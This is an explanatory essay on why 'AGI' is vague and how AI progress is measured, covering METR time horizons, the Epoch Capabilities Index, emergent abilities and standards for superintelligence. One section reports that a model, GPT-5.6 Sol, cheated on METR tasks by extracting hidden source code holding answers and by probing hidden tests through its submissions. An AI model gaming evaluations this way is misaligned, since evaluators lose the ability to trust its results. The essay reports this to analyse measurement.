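If Astra turns out to be an absolute borderline case, Brockman's claim and his critics' flat denials would both go beyond the evidence, and both sides should become less confident. Similarly, someone who learns that a ferry is borderline seaworthy doesn't know that it is seaworthy or that it is unseaworthy.

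A speaker can remove ambiguity by stating which definition of AGI she means, though that definition will usually still have borderline cases. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI is also a contested concept, meaning that rival groups know that others use the word differently and argue over it partly because it is a form of praise. In 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early leading model, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, so further test results would not have settled the argument.

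### Many abilities and no agreed weights

The thousand versions in the puzzle can be ranked in order because each is better than the last, but real systems often can't be. "Tall" is vague, but "taller" is not, since anyone who knows two people's heights can say which of them is taller. "Healthier", however, can be vague. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain in *Multidimensional adjectives* that whether Suzy is healthier overall than Bill depends on how healthy each of them is in various respects. The comparison is vague when there is more than one acceptable way to combine those respects, as there often is. Hedden and Nebel give the example of democracy in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and independent judges.

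"Generally intelligent" seems to be a word of this kind. Suppose two systems outperform the following percentages of people:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 55 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 90 | 55 |
| Memory | 20 | 55 |
| Understanding other people | 35 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 55 |
| Average with memory counted twice | 52 | 55 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 55 |

Each system is better at two of the four abilities. A is more general by the plain average, but B is more general if memory counts twice or if systems are ranked by their lowest score. Without a reason to prefer one of these rules, we can't say which system is more general.

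Being unable to rank systems A and B doesn't make them equally general. If they were equal, raising all of A's scores by one point would make A more general than B. But the improved A, though clearly more general than the old one, still scores lower than B if memory counts twice, so someone who couldn't rank the two systems before still can't.

Some pairs of systems have the same ranking however the abilities are weighted, as GPT-5 and GPT-4 do, with GPT-5 ahead. Such rankings would be rare if abilities were unrelated. If each of two systems had an even chance of leading on each of ten abilities, one would lead on all ten only about once in 500 comparisons. A new model usually improves on its predecessor at most things, so pairs without such a ranking are more likely among rival companies' models released around the same time.

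Letting the tests vote doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three systems finish in these orders:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | C | B | A |
| Memory | B | A | C |
| Planning | A | C | B |

Suppose three AI systems take three tests. B beats A on two of them, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two, so majority vote can't rank them consistently. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that elections have a general problem of this kind, and *Better than Average* (2021) applies his theorem to AI by treating test items as voters. With three or more systems, no method that uses only their order on each test can always produce a consistent ranking and meet three modest conditions: a system that beats another on every test ranks above it, the ranking of two systems doesn't depend on a third, and no single test decides the whole ranking.

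*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions under which benchmarks can still produce a meaningful ranking, and notes that the usual practice is to average the scores. Averaging avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of each lead as well as the order of the systems. But it also assumes that a gain in one ability offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate, and Legg and Hutter's formula makes a similar assumption. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that weighting every environment presupposes that success in all of them belongs on a single scale.

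AGI has borderline cases both because abilities improve gradually and because people disagree about how much each ability counts. If people agreed on the weights, every system would have a total score, but a small increase in that score would still never seem to make the difference between AGI and not AGI. An exact pass mark for each ability would settle whether a system had that ability, but people would still disagree about whether a system that passed seven out of ten was AGI.

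### Adding levels adds boundaries

Calling versions 500 to 750 "borderline AGI" would leave a committee with two boundaries to justify instead of one, and version 499 is hardly different from version 500. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because it is unclear where the unclear cases begin. More categories don't help, because they have boundaries too. For example, the six-level scale that Morris and colleagues proposed has five boundaries between its levels.

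Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that people don't talk about "borderline borderline cases", and Raffman found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid such phrases only because the phrases are confusing, just as people avoid saying that they know that they know something.

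Levels can still be useful because they make disagreements about a boundary less serious. A school that grades from A to F has more students near a boundary than a school that only passes or fails them, but a student between a B and a C has much less to lose. Similarly, two examiners who disagree about whether a system is Emerging or Competent are closer to agreement than two who disagree about whether it is AGI. This advantage disappears if something important depends on one level. If a law applied only to Competent AGI and above, people would argue about that boundary and ignore the rest.

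### The cloud from below and from inside

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AI progress to hiking up a mountain into cloud. The cloud represents AGI, and the clear air above it represents superintelligence. From below, the hikers talk about what it will be like to stand inside the cloud or above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze. It thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight, but there is no point at which they can say they have just entered the cloud. Later the haze thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above it.

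The hikers' idea of a cloud was useful even though the cloud had no sharp edge, because it gave them a reason to bring a rope for the stretch with poor visibility and a camera for the view from above. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is useful in the same way, but much less so once people are close to AGI. He wrote that it was "already getting a bit misty". His own bar for AGI is somewhat higher than the one Chen's group used in *Nature*, but he still considered it debatable whether AI had reached the cloud.

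Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", but she means a cloud of definitions. In the early 2000s, all of them described systems far beyond anything that existed, so the term worked well as a contrast with narrow AI, such as a program that reads postcodes. Current systems meet some of the definitions and fall well short of others, so the term no longer points in one general direction.

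Ord's image of a haze that thickens by degrees fits gradual progress along one scale. Toner's image of a cloud better fits uneven improvement across abilities. She points out that if AI had advanced from preschooler to high-school student to PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. The period of argument would then have been short. Because abilities are so uneven, years may pass between one system meeting the easiest definition and another meeting the hardest.

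Ord and Toner also disagree about whether the term "AGI" is still useful. Ord would keep it for forecasts. Toner thinks it stopped being useful in 2022, because the original ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways. She still likes "superintelligence" because AI is far enough from it. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. The US government's new use of the word has since added to the confusion.

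### Clear cases and chosen lines

A vague word can still be plainly true of some things and plainly false of others. ELIZA is not AGI on any serious definition, and version 1,000 is. Many decisions don't depend on the cases in between. Ord's forecast for AI with dramatic effects on civilisation has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Someone planning for that range loses little if people can't agree whether AGI arrived in 2026 or 2028.

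A commenter on *AGI is Here* argued that the vagueness is unnecessary, because a system is AGI only if it can do every computer task that a typical person can do, and a single failure shows that it is narrow. Another commenter replied that in practice a system would fail at a few tasks that seemed unimportant, and people would be tempted to call it mostly AGI. The strict definition also has borderline cases, because it depends on who counts as typical and what "can do" means.

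People can also choose a line. "Child" has no exact upper age limit in ordinary English, and a speaker can't give it one just by deciding to. But a legislature can set the age of majority at eighteen because it needs a rule for contracts and votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people judge such a line by how simple it is, how well it fits the clear cases and how fruitful it proves. It isn't correct or incorrect in the way a measurement is. A legal threshold for AGI could be reasonable by the same standards, even if the step just below it is no different from the step just above.

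The comparison with age is imperfect because people can't change when they turn eighteen, but developers can influence their models' test scores. If a company took on expensive duties when its model scored 90% on a set of tests, it could stop improving the model at 89%, or test it with a poor harness. A company that wanted to announce AGI could do the opposite. A chosen line for AGI therefore needs either a measurement that developers can't easily influence or a regulator who is allowed to look beyond the score. Letting developers choose the line is also risky. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that where agreed standards don't settle a vague specification, the result may be an arbitrary compromise.

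### Milestones to use instead

Toner would rather replace the term "AGI". In her experience, people mostly use it either to predict that something will change dramatically or to say that AI still has a long way to go. When people mean a prediction, she recommends they name the event that would cause the change. Her examples are fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration, though the last is no easier to test for than AGI.

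Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want to replace AGI with specific goals, and with several rather than one. They list eight meanings of "generality" in AI research, such as handling many tasks, learning new tasks and coping with unfamiliar data. They argue that such a vague goal makes bad science worse, because researchers can interpret almost any experiment afterwards as progress towards it.

Probably the most carefully described replacement is the self-sufficient AI population that Ajeya Cotra proposed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make chips from it, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. In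 early 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

The point at which an AI population needs no people is sharper than AGI in one respect. Somebody has to choose what percentage counts as "most cognitive tasks", whereas the number of people needed has a natural end point at zero. But nobody can test whether an AI population would last a century without people. Examiners could check whether a chip factory runs for a month with no staff, but they would have to guess the rest. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help, and it is unclear whether those people could be replaced.

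The self-sufficiency milestone depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. A model capable of running power stations wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still ran them all. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate quickly once they can, and people who disagree with her disagree about what will happen rather than about what a word means. The term "AGI" hides that disagreement, since someone who says that AGI is already here may think it absurd that AI could survive without people by 2036.

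Ord's preferred milestone, transformative AI, is less exact. His examples include AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the speed of technological progress. These could happen years apart, and nobody could confirm for some time that the unemployment was permanent. A forecaster may learn little from a more exact milestone, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, because its date could depend on a handful of jobs that the law reserves for people.

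"Fully automated AI research" lies in between. "Fully" suggests another natural cutoff, at zero human work. But people might still choose the research goals, approve the budget or check the results for safety. A company that kept one person for such work could say either that its research was fully automated or that it wasn't.

### Whether anything changes at the line

An uncertain boundary matters less if nothing special happens when a system crosses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued in 2025 that AGI "is not a milestone". They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, which unmistakably worked when they exploded and affected world politics almost at once. They argue that AGI will have neither feature, because no level of ability has special significance and companies will need decades to reorganise their work around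 AI. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year.

They also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. A model might be capable of brilliant medical research, but it can't do that research unless somebody lets it experiment on patients. So when a company releases a model, nobody can yet know whether it will transform anything, and an announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

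This argument is convincing for AGI as most people define it. Nothing in particular happens when a system overtakes the median skilled adult on one more task, and different definitions would put the line in different years. The argument from slow adoption is weaker where few people have to adopt anything. For example, a criminal could use a model to break into networks without retraining a workforce. AI companies are also unusually quick to use their own products, and Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable of it.

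This is why automated AI research is the most plausible exception. If AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes further improvements faster, small gains could lead to sudden ones. Whether the last step to full automation matters depends on what else slows research down. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days of work, and AI can do some share of that work almost instantly. In one case the project needs nothing else, and in the other it also needs 25 days of computer experiments that nobody can speed up.

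| Share of people's work automated | Speed-up with no experiments | Speed-up with 25 days of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | No limit | 5 times |

Automating the last 1% of the work hardly matters if research still has to wait for experiments, but it makes an enormous difference if the remaining people are all that delays everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many bottlenecks like experiments, including the cost of computing, the need for data that only real-world interaction can supply, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* similarly says it is a common mistake to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, or making one small measurable improvement after another.

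Gradual progress can still cross a real line in its effects. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and every generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation needs the same amount of research, the following ones take 6 months, then 3, and so on, so any number of generations would fit into two years. If each needs twice as much research as the last, every generation takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. The dividing line is where the amount of research each generation needs grows exactly as fast as the speed of research.

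Small steps in ability don't guarantee small steps in impact. AI that speeds up AI research may have a critical point, as a nuclear chain reaction does, and a reactor can reach that point through tiny adjustments. But a process just past its critical point looks much like one just short of it, so the threshold might become obvious only in hindsight. If each generation of AI doubled the speed of research but the next generation needed 1.9 times as much research, the first three would take 12, 11.4 and 10.8 months. At 2.1 times, they would take 12, 12.6 and 13.2 months.

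Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might cause some discontinuities. They want early warning systems for self-improvement, but they say that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself much, or could improve itself a lot without being AGI. Toner and Cotra could accept that. The remaining disagreement is about how much research would speed up as AI took over more of it. AI companies could investigate this now by recording what share of the time on each project people spend working and what share they spend waiting for experiments to finish.

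## Continuous scales, and whether progress comes in jumps

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46%. With a pass mark of 50%, the agents would have failed in both months, even though their success rate doubled. A continuous scale records that improvement, and people can use it without first agreeing on whether the agents are AGI.

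### Task length as a scale

METR's time horizon measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools, and METR fits a curve to the results:

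P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

P is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which P = 0.5, and β is how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from one minute to two. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives P = 0.8.

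A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

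### What the reliability bar does to the date

In late 2025 METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third (β is about 0.41).

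Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and the slope of the curve stays the same. A model that can do a task of 4 hours 49 minutes at the 80% bar should then arrive about 14 months after Opus 4.5 did it at the 50% bar. The same calculation works for other bars:

| Reliability bar | Longest task Opus 4.5 "can do" | Wait until a model can do a task of 4 h 49 min |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | None |
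| 80% | 27 min | 14 months |
| 90% | 7 min | 22 months |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 45 months |

Two people could therefore accept every measurement and still give dates for the same ability that are more than a year apart. The 90% and 99% rows are only extrapolations of the fitted curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. For example, if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

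Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% success threshold "does not address reliable performance". METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher thresholds. If so, raising the threshold delays when models reach a given horizon but doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. Marcus is still right that someone deciding whether to trust a model with a five-hour job next week needs results at a higher threshold.

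The wide gap between the two horizons suggests that slips accumulating over a task are not the whole reason models fail. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, in which case the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was 10.7 times. Some fairly short tasks must be hard for reasons unrelated to their length, which fits the finding that GPT-5 never completed a third of the tasks.

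### The recent values

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first four rows below come from those measurements. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
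| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 h to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | At least 16 h | Above the suite's reliable range |

Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. On the enlarged suite it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The calculation above uses four months because several later estimates are close to that figure. The wait for the 80% bar would be 10 months with a doubling time of 89 days and 22 months with one of 196 days.

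### What the hours depend on

The intervals grow so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. To locate a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 seemed to double the previous best horizon in two months, but that with an interval of 5 to 66 hours nobody could tell whether progress had sped up.

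The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, though the model was the same, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is expected, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount moves the trend line up or down without changing its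 slope. An error that affects only the long tasks could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A small gain in ability could take a model from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one and look like a leap. The 7-minute figure in the 90% row above is also doubtful, because shortening a task from 27 minutes to 7 may hardly make it easier for a model.

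### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

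| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these results robust. The lowest and highest results are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. The scoring rule therefore matters even more here than the choice between a 50% and an 80% threshold.

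Counting cheating as success gives the wrong answer if the question is whether the model can write the software. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving out the suspicious attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The 11.3 hours is probably best treated as a cautious estimate of how Sol would do without cheating. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

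### The same scale on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that many of them are so contrived that the results show almost nothing about wider automation. The tasks don't require working with other people, for instance, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in these ways. It adds that its human testers were new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

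OpenAI's figures on its own research provide a partial check. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates above them, taking the middle of each range as the task length:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
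| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80% horizons come from extending it to tasks far shorter than any in the table. Still, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so the slope of the curve had changed. If the slope also changed on METR's tasks, the 14-month wait in the earlier example would be too short.

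Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. The horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap is expected because a specialist may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the general programmers whose times set its length. The rest suggests that tidy tasks overstate the models' abilities. The kind of work also matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

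METR has begun to test models on less tidy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence of equally good judgement elsewhere.

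### Many benchmarks, one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers more than software by combining dozens of benchmarks. A plain average of the scores wouldn't work, because developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks, and 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch instead uses a form of item-response theory, the method that Burnell and colleagues suggested for combining tasks. It assumes that

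expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose one benchmark has scores for GPT-4 and a middling model, and another has scores for the middling model and GPT-6 Astra. The middling model links the two benchmarks, so Epoch can compare GPT-4 with Astra even though neither benchmark has scores for both.

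The ECI's curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how models do on it, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people. The ECI therefore has no human baseline. Epoch fixed the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model with 165 points is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

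On this scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and Astra 167 in September 2026. That month, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's own pace but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

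### Whether the abilities belong on one scale

A single number summarizes a model's ability well only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for this pattern in the scores of 39 models. On the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. For 19 models with results on five main tests, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. In human intelligence testing, the equivalent figure is usually 40% to 60%.

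Part of that 90% arises because later models tend to be better at everything, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the single factor still explained 77%. He got the same figure for seven models from April to September 2024, compared with 92% for seven models from the preceding year. He attributes the fall to developers specialising in different ways after a period when they all simply built larger models.

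The fall from 92% to 77% may be real, but two groups of seven models are very little evidence. Krakauer also sees signs of a second factor, which separates models that reason at length from those that mostly recall knowledge, but his statistical test didn't confirm it.

He also finds that models trade some abilities for others once their overall level is removed, because 7 of the 10 remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is above its own overall level on one test has to be below it on another, which with five tests would by itself produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations are more interesting, since competition mathematics still correlates positively with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

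A single number therefore seems reasonable for ranking models on tests like these five, which all use written questions with answers that are easy to check. The analysis can't show whether memory over several weeks or skill with people would follow the same factor, because none of the five tests measures them. On the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, which suggests that memory, at least, would not.

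### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at that size. If AGI appeared in the same way, a developer might get no warning.

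Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the way researchers scored the tests had created many of these jumps. An arithmetic answer with four of its five digits right got no marks. When the three researchers gave credit for nearly right answers, the improvement became gradual. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer's team also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

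The effect is easy to reproduce with a task that has several steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent and the model can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing the task is the chance for one step raised to the power of the number of steps:

| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | Practically 0 |
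| 0.90 | 0.35 | Practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The last improvement, from 0.95 to 0.99 per step, looks minor but adds 30 percentage points to the success rate on the ten-step task. Someone who only had scores for the 100-step task would see no progress for three generations of models and then a sudden success, which they could have predicted by measuring the individual steps.

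Later research found some jumps that scoring doesn't explain. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on several tests until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and that smoother scoring didn't remove this pattern. Abrupt changes can also happen inside a network. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described a short phase early in training when language models form circuits for continuing patterns that appeared earlier in a text, and quickly become much better at using the preceding text. A jump that is unpredictable at first may still become predictable. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that a little extra training on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, which helps researchers forecast when ordinary training will produce it.

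### Jumps between releases

A new release can seem like a jump because of the scale people use, or because they never saw the models in between. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, but Astra, the model that scored 62.7%, was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people when it reached the top of METR's graph, but Marcus notes that it was also not far off the ECI trend.

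Companies also test models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. When the unreleased models are included, the step becomes part of a steeper slope.

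That slope is uncertain too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two warnings from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A steeper slope would bring forward the forecast date for any chosen level of ability, but it would not mark one level as the start of AGI.

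### When a steep rise matters anyway

Researchers can use partial credit to see that a model is improving, but a partly correct answer may be worthless to someone who needs the task done. A bridge can fall down even if nine of the ten calculations in its design are correct. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for that person, and its steep rise from 0.11 to 0.90 is a real change in what they can use the model for, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

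Decisions can make the change even steeper. Suppose a company pays $50 to have each piece of an agent's work checked, and an error that gets through costs it $1,000. If checkers catch every error, checking is worthwhile when the agent fails more than 5% of the time. The company therefore checks everything at a 94% success rate and nothing at 96%, so the checkers could lose their jobs after an improvement of two percentage points. On a ten-step task, a 95% success rate overall requires a success rate of about 99.5% on each step.

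But the point at which the company should stop checking depends on its costs. If an error costs $100,000, the company should keep checking until the agent fails less than once in 2,000 attempts. Two companies with different costs can therefore have fairly sharp thresholds that are far apart, and neither threshold marks general intelligence.

### Where AGI would go on the scale

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people took METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, though the study had little bearing on AGI. To predict AGI's arrival from the trend, a forecaster has to choose which time horizon counts as AGI. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubling every four months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 14 months, a working year of 2,000 hours in 28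 months, and a 40-year career in about four years. METR's data provide no basis for choosing any of these as the threshold for AGI.

If AGI has to match people on tasks of any length, steady doubling of a system's time horizon never gets there, because the horizon is still finite on every date. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so it might be better to compare the system's success rate with that of skilled people at each length. The system would qualify once its rate was at least as high at every length. Forecasters would not have to pick a number of hours, but they would still have to say which people, which tasks, and how much more likely than people the system may be to fail on the tasks where it does worst.

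The ECI needs the same kind of decision, which is harder to make because the ECI has no human baseline. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* divides its scale into five levels and labels the top one "AGI", for systems that keep improving themselves across many kinds of test without help. But the thresholds between levels appear only as symbols in a formula, and the paper gives neither values for them nor data that would suggest any.

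Anders Celsius based his temperature scale on two points at which water changes state, freezing and boiling. Researchers haven't found a time horizon or an ECI score at which AI systems change in a comparable way. We could still define AGI as a time horizon of 2,000 hours or an ECI score of 180, but, as in the puzzle about the heap of wheat, a system just below the threshold would barely differ from one just above it.

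## Testing for superintelligence

A tester trying to find out whether a system is AGI can at least ask people to do the same tasks. Testing for ASI is harder because the system may be better than anyone who could take, set or mark the test. How much harder depends on the definition of superintelligence, since some definitions are much more demanding than others.

### Three standards

The least demanding standard is to outperform every individual human. A system that does this is at Level 5, the top of the scale by Morris and colleagues, who call a general system at that level ASI. The margin doesn't matter, so a chess program that reliably beat the world champion by a little would be at Level 5 for chess.

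Bostrom defines superintelligence as surpassing people by a wide margin. In 1998 he described it as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and his 2014 definition also requires a mind that greatly exceeds people.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires a superintelligent system to outperform "collective human expertise". A surgical system would have to beat the best surgeon and also the entire profession, with its journals, training hospitals and century of records. The advantage may be in speed as well as quality, so a system might qualify by doing ordinary research extremely fast.

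| Standard | What a tester has to find out |
|---|---|
| Better than every individual | Whether the system beats the best person at each task |
| Far better than the best | How big the gap is, on a scale with room above the best person |
| Better than organised humanity | Whether the system can do what large groups of experts, with time and money, can't |

### What stops working above human level

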